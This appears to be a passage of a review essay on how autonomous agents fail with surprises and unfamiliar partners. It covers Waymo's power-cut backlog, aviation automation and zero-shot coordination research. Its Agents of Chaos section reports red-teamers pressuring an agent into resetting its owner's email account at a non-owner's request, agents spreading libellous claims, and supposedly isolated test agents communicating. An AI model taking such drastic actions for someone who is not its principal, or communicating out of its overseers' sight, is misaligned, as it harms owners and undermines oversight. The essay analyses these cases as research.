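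The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but Waymo says the power cut also caused "a concentrated spike" in their requests for checks. A backlog formed, and some replies came so late that waiting cars added to the congestion. Waymo had introduced the checks as a precaution early in its deployment, and says they worked during smaller outages. It now wants to adapt them to its current fleet size.

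Such a backlog can grow even if no car gets worse at crossing junctions and the staff work as fast as usual. Suppose a company has 500 cars on the road and enough staff to answer 30 requests a minute. On a normal day each car asks for help once an hour, which makes about eight requests a minute, and the staff answer promptly. During a power cut, each moving car asks every ten minutes, so the staff at first receive 50 requests a minute and fall behind. The queue grows until about 200 cars are standing still. The 300 cars still moving then send 30 requests a minute, so the queue stops growing, but each car that asks for help waits nearly seven minutes for an answer.

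Waymo had foreseen dark signals, cars that needed confirmation and power cuts of a certain size, but it had not prepared for so many cars to need confirmation at once on streets that were already jammed. A test of one car at one dark junction would not have revealed this problem. A precaution that had suited a small fleet became a bottleneck as the company grew.

Stanford CIS notes that some driverless taxis were also blocking others, so clearing a street could require moving particular cars first. It suggests this may be difficult if the company's software and remote staff treat each car as independent.

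The cars' basic rule for dark traffic signals seems to have held up fairly well, but their fallback of asking for confirmation failed when there were too many requests. Waymo as a company limited further trouble by temporarily suspending the whole service. As city officials urged residents to stay off the streets, it directed its cars to pull over and park, and returned them to their depots in waves.

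The size of the failure is hard to judge because Waymo gives the number of signals crossed, but not the number of requests, the length of the delays or the number of cars that stalled. Its remedy is to send cars information about regional power cuts so that they can cross "more decisively". That should shorten the queue, but it also relies more on the car's own decisions. Waymo does not report how often a check had stopped a car from making a mistake, so outsiders cannot tell how much, if at all, the change reduces safety.

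### Six language-model agents and twenty researchers

Waymo could assume that whoever answered a car's request was authorised to do so, but an assistant that takes messages from many people must also work out whose instructions to follow. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues studied six such agents in February 2026. Twenty AI researchers interacted with the agents over two weeks, and the organisers encouraged them to try to break the systems.

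The agents ran on OpenClaw, open-source software that connects a language model to messaging, memory and other tools. Four used Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Each ran around the clock on its own virtual machine and had a human owner, an email account and access to the chat service Discord. The agents could run shell commands on their machines and edit the files that contained their memory and operating instructions, so a conversation could change how an agent behaved later.

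In one case, a researcher called Natalie asked Ash, an agent belonging to another researcher, Chris, to keep a fictional password secret. Ash agreed, within limits, but then revealed that the secret existed, though not what it was. Natalie asked it to delete the email about the secret. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, and when she kept pressing, it looked for other ways and mentioned a "nuclear" option, resetting the whole email account. It asked her to confirm, which she did twice. Ash then reset the account and lost access to its mail, without reliable verification that the secret was gone.

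This case combined three familiar elements: a request for confidentiality, a missing software tool, and the standard precaution of asking for approval before a drastic step. Ash asked the person who wanted the reset for approval, not the owner whose email it would disable. An agent with more respect for ownership could have told Natalie that it was unable to delete the email and referred her to Chris. Both robustness and recovery failed, because pressure from someone other than its owner led Ash to take a disproportionate action, and that action removed a tool it needed for later work.

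The study also found that unsafe practices spread from one agent to another, that agents shared libellous claims among themselves, and that others got into loops of repeated actions. During setup, for example, the researchers told an agent to check its email and respond when appropriate. It kept answering messages it had already answered because nobody had specified when to stop, so they eventually restricted it to unread emails. Two such agents writing to each other might still loop, since every reply would arrive as a new unread email. The telephone feature that kept retrying calls had a similar flaw, but language-model agents can also pass on false claims and unsafe practices in their messages. In August 2026, the research organisation METR reported that OpenAI test agents that were supposedly isolated from one another had also communicated the month before.

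The agents did not always fail. Shapira and colleagues label four of the sixteen cases in their timeline "defensive" and report failed attempts to break the agents. The agents answered routine emails themselves and passed suspicious or unusual ones to their owners. They also tended to ask for detailed instructions, even when told to act autonomously. Asking probably prevented some harm, but it is a weak safeguard if an agent asks the wrong person. The researchers judge that the agents could carry out well-defined tasks but could not reliably recognise when a task exceeded their competence or when to defer to their owner.

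It is debatable whether the danger was unanticipated. OpenClaw's security recommendations warn against giving untrusted people direct access to an agent through channels such as Discord, and the researchers knowingly went against them. The general risk was therefore well known, but nobody had predicted that a request for secrecy would lead to a disabled mail account.

The study cannot show how often such failures happen, and was not meant to. It was a search for vulnerabilities, and one example is enough to prove that one exists. The participants were AI experts who were trying to cause trouble, and the software was at an early stage. Before an upgrade on 10 February, for instance, scheduled tasks often failed to run. An ordinary owner with a more restricted agent might see far fewer problems, but a public agent may face attackers for much longer than the study's two weeks.

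### Eighteen aviation incidents and accidents

In aviation, automated systems have shared control with people and with one another for decades. Much of this automation follows fixed rules, so it can show which problems arise without machine learning. *When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate* (Woods, 2025) summarises a re-analysis by Rayo and colleagues of eighteen aviation incidents and accidents. They used automation-centred process tracing, which follows an event step by step and concentrates on what the automated systems did as well as on the crew. The analyst looks for mismatches between the human roles, the machine roles and the actual situation, and for how they develop and are resolved.

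Rayo and colleagues found that automated systems can constrain, counteract or override a crew's attempts to deal with a worsening situation. A pilot may understand the problem and choose a reasonable remedy, but the automation can work against it. She then has to deal with both the original fault and the automation.

Automated systems can also interfere with one another. One may hide another's misbehaviour, or compensate for it in a way that puts the aircraft in an unusual state. For example, an autopilot might hold the wings level while a fault elsewhere pulls the aircraft to one side. The flight feels normal while the autopilot steers harder and harder. When it reaches its limit, it hands control to the pilot, who has had little warning and must now fly an aircraft that is difficult to control. Woods lists late and abrupt transfers of control among the difficulties that crews face.

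Connections between systems can also undo a backup. An aircraft may carry two systems so that one can take over if the other fails, but both may fail together if they depend on the same faulty sensor. Rayo and colleagues found that complex automation can make such connections hard to see. Systems meant to catch failures can also miss a fault and delay the crew's diagnosis, or raise a false alarm that leads the crew to do the wrong thing.

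Boeing's MCAS software, which contributed to two crashes of the 737 MAX in 2018 and 2019, illustrates several of these findings, though those crashes may not have been among the eighteen events. MCAS could push the aircraft's nose down automatically. Its designers and test pilots expected crews to handle a failure with an existing checklist for runaway trim, a fault in which the controls that balance the aircraft keep moving on their own. But the instrument faults that triggered MCAS also set off a stream of alarms, so pilots were busy diagnosing several problems when the nose began to drop. Boeing's procedure did not account for that extra workload.

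In the re-analysis, Woods also says that flight crews are central to resolving automation problems, because they can change which systems are active and what each controls. This is harder when the aircraft does not clearly show which system has authority over what, or when alerts obscure important information. Crews may also have little time to think, because automation problems can speed events up or occur during a busy phase of flight.

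Woods reports the findings mostly as things that automation "can" do. He does not name the eighteen events, explain how the researchers chose them or say how many involved each problem. The findings give designers a useful list of mechanisms to check, but they do not show that automation makes flying more dangerous overall. The study also looked at how automation helped.

### Safeguards that failed when they were needed

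In each case, somebody had prepared a response to trouble, but the trouble also undermined something the response depended on. Cruise's software had to locate the pedestrian, but the fall that put her in danger also hid most of her body from the laser sensors. Waymo's confirmation checks required prompt replies, but the power cut that made cars request help also created the backlog. Ash's request for approval was useful only if it reached someone independent of the person pressing for the reset. The MCAS checklist relied on pilots having time to diagnose the fault, but the instrument failures took up that time.

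A safeguard that works when engineers trigger it under otherwise normal conditions may still fail in the event it is meant for, so they learn more if they also reproduce that event's other effects. For the hospital robot, this would mean testing its call for help during a fire drill, when the porters who would normally answer are busy directing visitors to the stairs.

The cases also suggest that combinations of known factors matter more than wholly new factors. Pedestrians, power cuts and requests for secrecy are all ordinary. But hindsight probably exaggerates this pattern, since investigators can break almost any accident into familiar parts once they know what happened. That does not mean engineers could realistically have identified the combination beforehand.

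These cases are also not a fair sample of what happens when agents meet surprises. The Cruise collision seriously injured someone, and Waymo's cars stalled in public, where people could film them. Shapira and colleagues set out to find failures, and Rayo and colleagues chose events that had already become incidents or accidents. Less dramatic problems are easier to miss. When NHTSA investigated Cruise, it had received two reports of crashes involving pedestrians under its reporting order for automated vehicles. It also found, through public reports, two cases of cars encroaching on pedestrians in crossings.

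Successful recoveries are even less likely to attract attention. If a fallback works 999 times in 1,000, an accident investigator will usually see only the one failure. The Volpe Center, a research centre of the US Department of Transportation, found from data on normal flights that pilots regularly face failures, malfunctions and systems that do not work as expected. Most flights still end safely. Without a count of the surprises that agents and crews handled well, nobody can calculate from these cases how often a safeguard fails, or conclude that agents would be safer without it.

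## Why do agents fail with unfamiliar partners, and what training helps?

In simulations, researchers can pair one agent with many partners and record every score, so they can count successes as well as failures, which accident reports do not allow. In these experiments, agents that do almost perfectly with the partners they trained with often do badly with strangers who are just as skilled and have the same goal.

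### How self-play produces private conventions

Self-play means training an agent against or alongside copies of itself. It has produced programs that beat the best human players at Go and poker. Cooperation is harder in one respect, because there are often several equally good ways to work together, and the agents succeed only if both choose the same one.

Suppose two delivery robots meet head-on in a narrow corridor. Each can move to its own left or right. If both go left or both go right, they pass each other and score 1. Otherwise they block each other and score 0.

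At the start of training, both robots choose at random. Let p be the probability that the first robot goes left and q the probability that the second one does. Their expected score is pq + (1 − p)(1 − q), which is 0.5 when p and q are both 0.5. Neither side is better yet, but the first few trials may by chance include slightly more successes on the left. The learning algorithm makes successful choices more frequent, so p and q rise to, say, 0.55. Going left now succeeds 55% of the time and going right only 45%, so further trials push both robots further left. Their expected score is 0.82 when p and q reach 0.9, and 1 at the end of training, when both robots always go left.

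A second pair may have more early successes on the right, learn to keep right through the same process, and also score 1. If the hospital puts one robot from each pair in the corridor, they score 0 every time. Testing either robot with its original partner would not reveal any fault. Each pair has learned a private convention, meaning one that a stranger cannot know beforehand.

If half of all training runs end on each side, two robots from separate runs will match half the time and score 0.5 on average. A match is less likely when there are more possible conventions. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses a game in which four agents start at the centre of a small grid and have to reach four different destinations, which they can share out in 24 ways. Agents that had trained together scored 990 points on average, but agents from separate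 training runs scored 77.

Sometimes one choice stands out even to strangers. Suppose the corridor has a single passing bay, and two robots that both head for it score 0.9 because of the short delay. Robots trained by self-play can still settle on both choosing left or both choosing right, which scores 1. A robot meeting a stranger should choose the bay, since guessing a side scores 0.5 on average. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) turns this reasoning into a training method that randomly swaps the labels of interchangeable choices, so that agents cannot rely on them. The designers have to know which choices are interchangeable, though, and many corridors have no passing bay.

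### Cross-play, ad hoc teamwork and zero-shot coordination

Cross-play means pairing agents that trained separately, to see whether they can work together. Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination*, give the usual formula for two agents. One training run produces the pair A₁ and A₂, and another run of the same method produces B₁ and B₂. If J(x, y) is the average score of x and y together, the cross-play score is the average, over many such runs, of

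½ [J(A₁, B₂) + J(B₁, A₂)].

The cross-play gap is the self-play score minus the cross-play score. For the corridor robots it is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Researchers can also take the second pair from a different training method, which is usually a harder test.

Ad hoc teamwork is the general problem of cooperating with a teammate the agent has never met, without agreeing on a plan first. Stone, Kaminka and colleagues described it in a 2010 paper. Zero-shot coordination is the narrower problem of cooperating with independently trained partners without practicing together. Kang and colleagues restrict the term to partners from the same training process, but others use it for any unfamiliar partner, including people. Two separately trained robots from the same manufacturer would face zero-shot coordination in the narrow sense. A robot that meets another company's lift agent needs ad hoc teamwork.

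### Overcooked and the 2019 experiment with people

Most of this research uses a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks share a kitchen. They put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it on a plate and deliver it to a counter. In Ni and colleagues' version, each delivery earns 20 points and a game lasts 400 time steps. The kitchens differ in how much cooperation they require. In Forced Coordination, a wall of counters separates the cooks, so one has to pass the onions to the other. In Cramped Room, either cook can do every step, but they keep getting in each other's way.

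Carroll, Shah and colleagues introduced this version in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019). They trained some agents by self-play and related methods, and another alongside a simple model that imitated recordings of people playing together. The self-play agents did very well with themselves, but with a model of human play as their partner, they did significantly worse than the agent trained for such a partner. When 60 people recruited online played with the agents, the same pattern appeared in a weaker form.

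This made it hard to argue that an agent that plays well will also play well with people. It also suggested that developers would need recordings of human play, which are expensive to collect. Later studies weakened the case for these recordings, because several agents trained without human data have worked fairly well with people. But self-play alone still fails to prepare agents for unfamiliar partners. In Kang and colleagues' 2026 experiments, self-play agents scored 200 in Forced Coordination when paired with their own copies and 10 when paired with agents from other training runs.

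### Opponents that look for the weakness

An unfamiliar partner that follows a different convention causes trouble by accident, but an opponent can also deliberately search for behaviour that makes a particular agent fail. Researchers call a strategy trained to do this an adversarial policy.

In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) studied physical contests between simulated human-like robots. They kept one robot's program fixed and trained an opponent against it. In one contest, a runner has to get past a blocker. The trained blocker hardly stood up, but its odd movements on the ground made the runner stumble without any contact. The runner did much better against the same blocker when the researchers hid those movements from it. The blocker had therefore won by showing the runner unfamiliar movements, not by being stronger or more skilled.

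Much stronger agents can also have this problem. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) describes an attacker trained to beat KataGo, a Go program far better than any human player. The attacker won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although it did not play Go well in general. Its main strategy was to lead KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then surround the ring. KataGo did not recognise that the ring was in danger until it was too late. A human expert could learn the strategy and use it without a computer's help.

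In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tried to defend against the attack by training on hand-built positions, training repeatedly against new attackers, and using a different type of neural network. Some of these defences stopped known attacks, but none withstood an attacker freshly trained against it. Most of the new attacks that worked reliably were variations on the same ring.

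Self-play had given KataGo much more experience of positions that arise between strong players than of positions that only a strange opponent would create. Go also favours the defender, because its rules are fixed and its board is small. But the attackers could practise against an unchanging program as often as they liked. A visitor who meets a hospital robot can't do that, although another company's software might be able to if it dealt with the same robot for months.

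### Training with a population of partners

The most common remedy is to train with many different partners. Fictitious Co-Play, which Strouse, McKee and colleagues published in 2021, trains several self-play pairs from different random starts. It saves copies early, midway and at the end of training, which gives a mix of beginners and experts. A new agent then trains with all the copies. Other methods vary the partners by changing their rewards, for instance by penalizing one partner for carrying plates and rewarding another for standing still.

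Kang and colleagues compared several remedies in four kitchens. Each table cell gives an agent's average score with copies of itself, followed by its score with agents from other runs of the same method.

| Training method | Counter Circuit | Coordination Ring | Cramped Room | Forced Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 158 / 32 | 287 / 41 | 253 / 187 | 200 / 10 |
| Population (Fictitious Co-Play) | 103 / 107 | 159 / 166 | 224 / 227 | 128 / 140 |
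| Generated partners (GAMMA) | 66 / 74 | 143 / 142 | 181 / 182 | 108 / 129 |
| Varied kitchens (CEC) | 82 / 52 | 203 / 175 | 221 / 219 | 112 / 81 |
| State blocking | 246 / 168 | 333 / 316 | 257 / 256 | 193 / 160 |

The population nearly eliminated the gap, but this was partly because its agents did worse with their own copies. A small gap is therefore a poor measure of success by itself. In Counter Circuit, GAMMA had a gap of 8 points and state blocking had a gap of 78, yet state blocking scored more than twice as much with strangers.

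State blocking, Kang and colleagues' own method, picks a state of the game, such as a cook standing in a particular place, and penalises the training partner for getting close to it. The partner then has to find another way of making soup. The main agent trains partly with copies of itself and partly with these penalised partners, and is not given the states they are avoiding. In Counter Circuit, the cross-play score fell from 168 to 38 without the penalised partners and to 69 without the copies. Kang and colleagues tuned their method separately for each environment, so its lead over the other methods may be smaller in a new kitchen.

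A population of training partners can fail because it leaves out too many conventions. In the game with four destinations, Fictitious Co-Play raised the cross-play score from 77 to only 236, while state blocking reached 957. A population can also include partners that are different but teach an agent little, such as a cook who may not go near the plates. Kang and colleagues' method therefore gradually stops blocking essential states. When they instead chose which states to block uniformly at random, the score in Counter Circuit fell from 168 to 119.

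Training for strangers may also not be worthwhile if most partners are familiar. In *Towards Zero-Shot Coordination between Teams of Agents*, Abderezaei, Lin and colleagues (2025) extended Overcooked to teams of three and five. They trained agents with a mix of the agents' own copies and partners from a population. In teams of five, these agents outperformed self-play agents only when at least three teammates were strangers. A hospital with four robots of its own and one visiting robot might therefore do better with self-play, at least in corridors where the robots can mostly work independently.

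### Generating partners that nobody trained

Training hundreds of partners takes time, so some researchers use a generative model to produce more from the ones they have. The model compresses recordings of play into a short list of numbers that describes how a partner behaves, and it can turn such a list back into actions. Researchers can choose numbers between those of two known partners to get a new partner whose behaviour lies between theirs. GAMMA, the method in the table, works this way.

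The generated partners are only as varied as the recordings. If every recorded cook carries one onion at a time straight to the pot, the model has little basis for producing a cook who stacks onions on the counter first. Missing observations can reduce the variety further. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (Yang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that see only the squares around them. Partners who behave differently out of sight look alike in the recordings, and the model tends to merge them. Yang and colleagues reduce this problem by using both cooks' observations when training the model, which raised the score in one kitchen from 163 to 182.

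### TALENTS and its 119 participants

An agent that has trained with many partners still has to work out which kind it is playing with. *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2025) introduced TALENTS, an agent that trains with generated partners and infers its current partner's strategy during play. A longer paper, *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025), reports the same experiment with people and more tests with artificial partners.

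The researchers recorded games between trained agents and fitted a generative model that predicts a player's next few actions. They sorted the model's descriptions of behaviour into clusters, each representing a type of partner. They then trained TALENTS with generated partners from one cluster at a time, giving it the partner's type so it could learn a suitable response to each type.

With a stranger, nobody supplies the type. Each cluster c therefore predicts the partner's next action, and TALENTS gives more weight to clusters whose predictions fit. After every action it updates the weight w of each cluster in two steps:

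1. Multiply w by exp(−ηℓ), where ℓ is the negative logarithm of the probability that the cluster gave to the action, and η sets the speed of learning. Then rescale the weights so that they add up to 1.
2. Replace w by (1 − α)w + α/K, where K is the number of clusters and α is a small number.

TALENTS then acts as it learned to act with the type that has the highest weight. The second step keeps every type under consideration in case the partner changes strategy. Suppose there are two types, η is 1, and a partner makes 100 moves that are each three times as likely under the first type. The partner then switches to moves that are three times as likely under the second. With the first step alone, the agent would need about 100 of the new moves before the two weights were equal. With both steps and α at 0.01, it needs about five before the second type has the higher weight.

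An experiment supported this design. When researchers replaced the partner halfway through a game with one that had different preferences, a version of TALENTS without the second step did not update its estimate and lost points in the second half.

The researchers also tested TALENTS with twelve artificial partners it had not trained with, in a harder version of Overcooked with two recipes and time limits on orders. The table gives average scores after training on agents with varied preferences. The last column gives scores for an agent that learned a single policy for the whole population.

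| Kitchen | TALENTS | GAMMA | Single policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 842 | 574 | 470 |
| Hallway | 643 | 513 | 454 |
| Ring | 648 | 388 | 640 |
| Forced Coordination | 57 | 48 | 79 |

TALENTS did best in Open and Hallway. In Ring, its lead over the single policy was well within the margin of error, and in Forced Coordination it did worse. The researchers suggest it struggled in Forced Coordination because many generated partners are incompetent or uncooperative. If a partner on the far side of the counter never passes an onion, the agent scores nothing and learns little about making soup. The training method also spent more time on difficult partners, which made the problem worse.

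For the experiment with people, the researchers recruited 119 participants through the online platforms Prolific and CloudResearch. Each participant was assigned one kitchen (Hallway, Open or Forced Coordination) and played three four-minute rounds there, one each with TALENTS, GAMMA and the single-policy agent. The session took about 30 minutes and paid $7, plus up to $3 for performance. The researchers slowed the agents to human speed, because people take only three or four actions in the time an agent takes ten.

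After each round, participants rated workload, team fluency, trust in the agent, coordination and satisfaction on seven-point scales. The researchers excluded inactive participants from the scores and survey answers from those who failed attention checks. TALENTS teams scored significantly higher than teams with either of the other agents (F(2,166) = 5.76, p = .003). Participants also rated TALENTS higher than the single-policy agent for fluency (F(2,122) = 4.31, p = .02) and trust (F(2,122) = 3.23, p = .04). Neither paper reports a significant advantage for TALENTS over GAMMA on those two ratings.

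Judging by the numbers in brackets, after exclusions about 86 participants remained in the analysis of scores and 64 in the analysis of ratings. By a standard conversion, the choice of agent explains about 6% of the variation in scores that remains after allowing for differences between participants and kitchens. That is a real but modest benefit, and a four-minute round is too short to show much about what happens once people get used to an agent.

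### How inference can fail

Ni and colleagues use a small signalling game to show why inference is useful. Alice sees a number from 1 to 4 and sends one of the letters A to D. Bob can guess the number, which gains him a point if he is right and loses him one if he is wrong, or pass for no points. He then learns the true number, and they play 16 rounds. Each trained pair develops its own code. With a stranger, a careful Bob could pass the first time he sees each of three letters and infer the fourth by elimination, so he would pass at most three times and score at least 13.

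However, when Ni and colleagues trained a single agent with more and more partners, it increasingly used one compromise strategy that did not adapt to any of them. They got better results by training a separate specialist for each group of similar partners and choosing one during play. To choose correctly, the method must tell the groups apart. It does this by predicting the partner's intentions, such as picking up an onion or delivering a dish, from a list that researchers write in advance. If the list is too coarse, two strategies can look the same and the agent may choose the wrong specialist.

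*CooT* (Wang, Chuang and colleagues, 2026) avoids such lists. Its agent uses a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, to predict the best response to a partner from records of their last five games together. Across five Overcooked kitchens it scored 69 on average, compared with 56 for an agent that had learned one policy for a population. Two rival methods that first compress the partner's behaviour into a short description scored 40 and 36. Wang and colleagues think the compression loses relevant details and can produce misleading descriptions of unfamiliar partners, which can be worse than having no description.

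Adapting also takes time. When Wang and colleagues replaced one partner with another, their agent took one to six games to recover, 3.7 on average. The agent did worse when given more than five past games, probably because the older games no longer reflected how the partner was playing. A delivery robot that needed six deliveries to adjust to each new nurse might spend much of a busy shift adjusting.

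Inference is harder still when the partner keeps moving out of view. Yang and colleagues' agent estimates where a hidden partner is and what she will probably do next. In their Open kitchen it scored 249, compared with 166 for the next best method. In Forced Coordination the scores were 25 and 24, too close to count as an improvement.

### Changing the kitchen as well as the partner

An agent that always trains in one kitchen can memorise a routine for it. If the layout of counters and pots keeps changing, no fixed routine works, and the agent may have to learn more general habits, such as keeping out of a partner's way. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) found in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* that training across many layouts can help agents work with new partners.

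Kang and colleagues' comparison gives mixed support for training in varied kitchens, which they call CEC. In Coordination Ring, CEC scored 175 in cross-play, slightly above the population method's 166. In Counter Circuit, CEC scored 52 and the population method 107, even though CEC trained for 3 billion steps and the population method for 30 million. Both methods beat self-play in all four kitchens. But the comparison may understate the benefit of varied kitchens, because the other agents trained in the same kitchens where they were tested.

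Studies often train a separate agent for each environment, as Yang and colleagues did for each kitchen. Their results are therefore weak evidence of how a robot would perform if it moved to another hospital and met new staff at the same time. Varying the environment during training addresses this problem more directly than the other remedies, but it requires a simulator that developers can change freely, and the changes must resemble those the agent will meet.

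### Language models in a shared maze

Language-model agents, unlike the cooks in Overcooked, can talk to a stranger and agree on a convention. *The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 32 models do this on six-by-six mazes. About 30% of the squares were walls, and the shortest route usually took seven to nine steps.

Each model first solved mazes alone, either with a complete map or with two partial maps that together showed everything. It then worked with a copy of itself. Each copy received one partial map, with about half the squares hidden, and the two had to agree on every move. They could exchange messages in any format for up to 50 turns. Each model attempted 100 mazes in each condition. Another model, GPT-4.1, extracted the route from each conversation, and checks with other graders gave similar results.

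The score was (a − b)/a, where a is the length of the shortest route and b is the distance left to the goal from the last valid position. A pair that stopped two steps short on an eight-step route would score 0.75. Half the models scored close to 1 when working alone with the full map. About a third did noticeably worse with two partial maps, and almost all did worse again when they had to work with a copy of themselves. The drop was especially large for small models trained to imitate larger ones, such as GPT-5-nano.

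Two copies of Grok-3 failed much like the robots in the corridor. Both described squares with pairs of numbers, but one gave the row first and the other gave the column first. Their first messages didn't reveal the mismatch because the start, (1,1), and the goal, (5,5), mean the same in either order. Unlike self-play agents, these copies had not trained together on the task, so being identical did not give them a shared convention. They needed to state one, as better pairs did. OpenAI's o3 opened by defining its coordinates, giving its starting position and asking for the missing squares, while GPT-4.1-mini explained only what the map symbols meant.

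GPT-4.1-mini and o3 together scored 0.77 when o3 spoke first and 0.62 when GPT-4.1-mini did, partly because o3 tended to copy its partner's vaguer style. Two weaker models also did substantially better when o3 wrote a single opening message and they continued without it. Bringing o3 in later helped less, and the benefit shrank the longer the weaker models had been talking. The hospital robot would probably benefit more from agreeing with a new lift agent on what "floor 2" means before the first booking than from calling for help after a failed delivery.

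Two weak models from different companies sometimes did worse together than either did with a copy of itself. But Grok-3-mini stayed close to its own high score with several partners because it questioned wrong moves and rechecked the map. These results are some evidence that cooperation is a separate skill from solving the problem.

A maze is a narrow test, and all the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the drops may be larger or smaller with current models. Shapira and colleagues' agents, which ran on newer models in February 2026, still got into loops and passed on false claims. But the study did not compare the same agents alone and together on the same task, so it cannot show whether the gap has narrowed.

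### How new is a new partner?

Nearly all the Overcooked studies test agents with partners they did not train with, though these partners may still be of the same kind as the training partners.

| Study | Training partners | Artificial test partners | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kang and colleagues | Copies, and partners that avoid certain states | Agents from other runs and other training methods | 40 |
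| Ni and colleagues | Ten agents with randomly varied rewards | Ten more agents made in the same way | None |
| Wang and colleagues | 36 agents with hidden preferences | 10 or 15 agents from the same original pool | 36 |
| TALENTS | Generated from three populations in turn | Twelve agents with varied preferences | 119 |
| Yang and colleagues | Generated from recorded play | Twelve agents with varied preferences, and three bots in a mining game | 66 |

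The TALENTS results give an idea of how much the family can matter. All twelve test partners were new to the agent and had varied preferences. In the Ring kitchen, the single-policy agent scored 289 with them after training on a Fictitious Co-Play population, but 640 after training on other agents with varied preferences. In the Open kitchen, the scores were 427 and 470, so training on the same family does not always help this much.

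People are a better test because, unlike artificial test partners, they were not generated by the same program as the training partners. Testing with people can also change how agents rank. In Wang and colleagues' Coordination Ring kitchen, an agent trained with a population of partners that had hidden preferences was among the best with artificial test partners, scoring 41, while an agent that imitated recorded games scored 26. With 36 human participants, the agent trained with the population still scored 41, but the imitator scored 51. Wang and colleagues' own agent scored 64 with people, and half the participants chose it as their favourite, although it had not been the best with artificial partners in that kitchen.

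TALENTS, state blocking and Yang and colleagues' method also outperformed the methods they were compared with when paired with people, which is the best evidence that training with varied partners helps with partners outside the family used in training. But the participants played the same game as the training partners, with the same goal and moves, and usually for only a few minutes. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* acknowledges that its agent can truly generalise only to teammates who behave similarly to those in its training data.

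A lift agent might offer the robot a faster lift later if the robot gives up its place in the queue. Such a partner is new in a stronger sense, because no partner in training could make that kind of offer. Training with more cooks who prefer onions or plates would not prepare an agent for it. A harder test would use partners built by developers who had no part in the training, and would let those partners do things that the agent's designers had not put in the simulator.

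## How can requirements be written for situations nobody has listed?

Engineers cannot train or test a robot with a lift agent that does not exist yet. The hospital still has to decide, before it buys the robot, what the robot must do when such an agent arrives. It needs a specification, a statement of required behaviour precise enough to judge whether the agent met it. Specifications usually rest on assumptions, for example about how soon a lift comes or how hard a car can brake. Five forms of specification are in use or under discussion, and they differ most in what they still require of an agent when an assumption turns out to be false.

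### The worst case in a chosen set

Engineers can choose a set of situations and require the agent to do as well as possible in the worst of them. Let each situation s combine an environment with partners who behave in a certain way. Let π be the agent's policy, meaning its rule for choosing actions, and let U(π, s) be its score in s. The worst-case requirement selects the policy that achieves

max over π of [min over s of U(π, s)].

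Another version uses regret, which is the score an agent misses by not having the best policy for its situation. If U\*(s) is the best score that any policy could get in s, the regret is R(π, s) = U\*(s) − U(π, s). The requirement then selects the policy that achieves

min over π of [max over s of R(π, s)].

The two versions can favour different robots. Suppose the hospital robot can also reach the upper floors by a long ramp. The table shows how many of twenty deliveries arrive on time, using invented figures, for three policies and two lift agents.

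| Policy | Prompt lift agent | Erratic lift agent | Worst score | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always book a lift | 20 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Always take the ramp | 12 | 12 | 12 | 8 |
| Book a lift, but take the ramp after three minutes | 18 | 10 | 10 | 2 |

The worst-case requirement selects the ramp, so the hospital makes eight fewer on-time deliveries out of every twenty whenever its lift agent is prompt. The regret requirement selects the robot that switches, which never falls more than two deliveries short of the best policy.

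If the scenarios also include a day when the lifts and the ramp are both closed, every policy scores 0 on that day. All policies then have the same worst case, so the worst-case requirement can't be used to distinguish a good robot from a useless one. *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2025) describes the same problem in training, where an imaginary opponent called nature picks the scenarios. If nature keeps picking hopeless ones, the agent learns nothing. Using regret instead of the score avoids this, because every policy has zero regret in a hopeless scenario and nature gains nothing by picking it.

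But even when a requirement is based on regret, a wide set can make the robot perform worse. In the narrow corridor, the robot and a stranger must both keep left or both keep right. If the set includes people who always keep left and people who always keep right, a robot that goes left has a regret of 0 with the first group and 1 with the second. A robot that chooses at random has an expected regret of 0.5 with either group, which is the smallest possible worst case. To meet the requirement, the robot would therefore have to choose at random even in a hospital where 95% of people keep left. It would get past half the people it meets, whereas going left would get it past 95%.

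One remedy is to narrow the set of teammates considered. *ROTATE* (2025), a training method for ad hoc teamwork, minimises the worst regret over competent teammates only. It also explains why the worst case matters. If engineers knew which teammates would turn up and how often, they could maximise the average score, because the policy with the highest average score would also have the lowest average regret. Without those frequencies, they have to guard against the worst teammate they consider plausible. Limiting the set to competent teammates makes sense for training, but it excludes people such as a visitor who stands in front of the lift looking at his phone.

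Whichever version the hospital chooses, the guarantee covers only partners in the set. With a partner outside it, the robot could do anything without breaching the requirement. Widening the set reduces that risk but makes the robot more cautious with the partners already in it.

### Recovery within a time limit

A requirement can also state the result that must hold without listing what might disturb it. Signal temporal logic, or STL, is a formal language for requirements on quantities that change over time, such as a distance or the number of samples waiting. It combines simple conditions with "always", "eventually" and "until", each limited to a stretch of time. For example, an STL formula can require that a drone always stay at least 1.5 metres from the nearest building during a 130-second flight. The formula does not mention wind, loads or partners, so it applies whatever pushes the drone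 off course.

"Always" is a poor fit for agents that will sometimes fall short. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *An STL-based Formulation of Resilience in Cyber-Physical Systems*, give the example of a self-driving car that leaves its lane because a neighbouring vehicle crowds it. From then on the car has broken the rule for good, whether it returns to the lane at once or never. Chen and colleagues therefore write resilience as a separate formula. If φ is the condition that should hold, the formula is

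R(φ) = ¬φ U[0, α] G[0, β) φ,

where ¬ means "not", U means "until" and G means "always". If φ is violated now, it must become true within time α and then stay true for at least time β.

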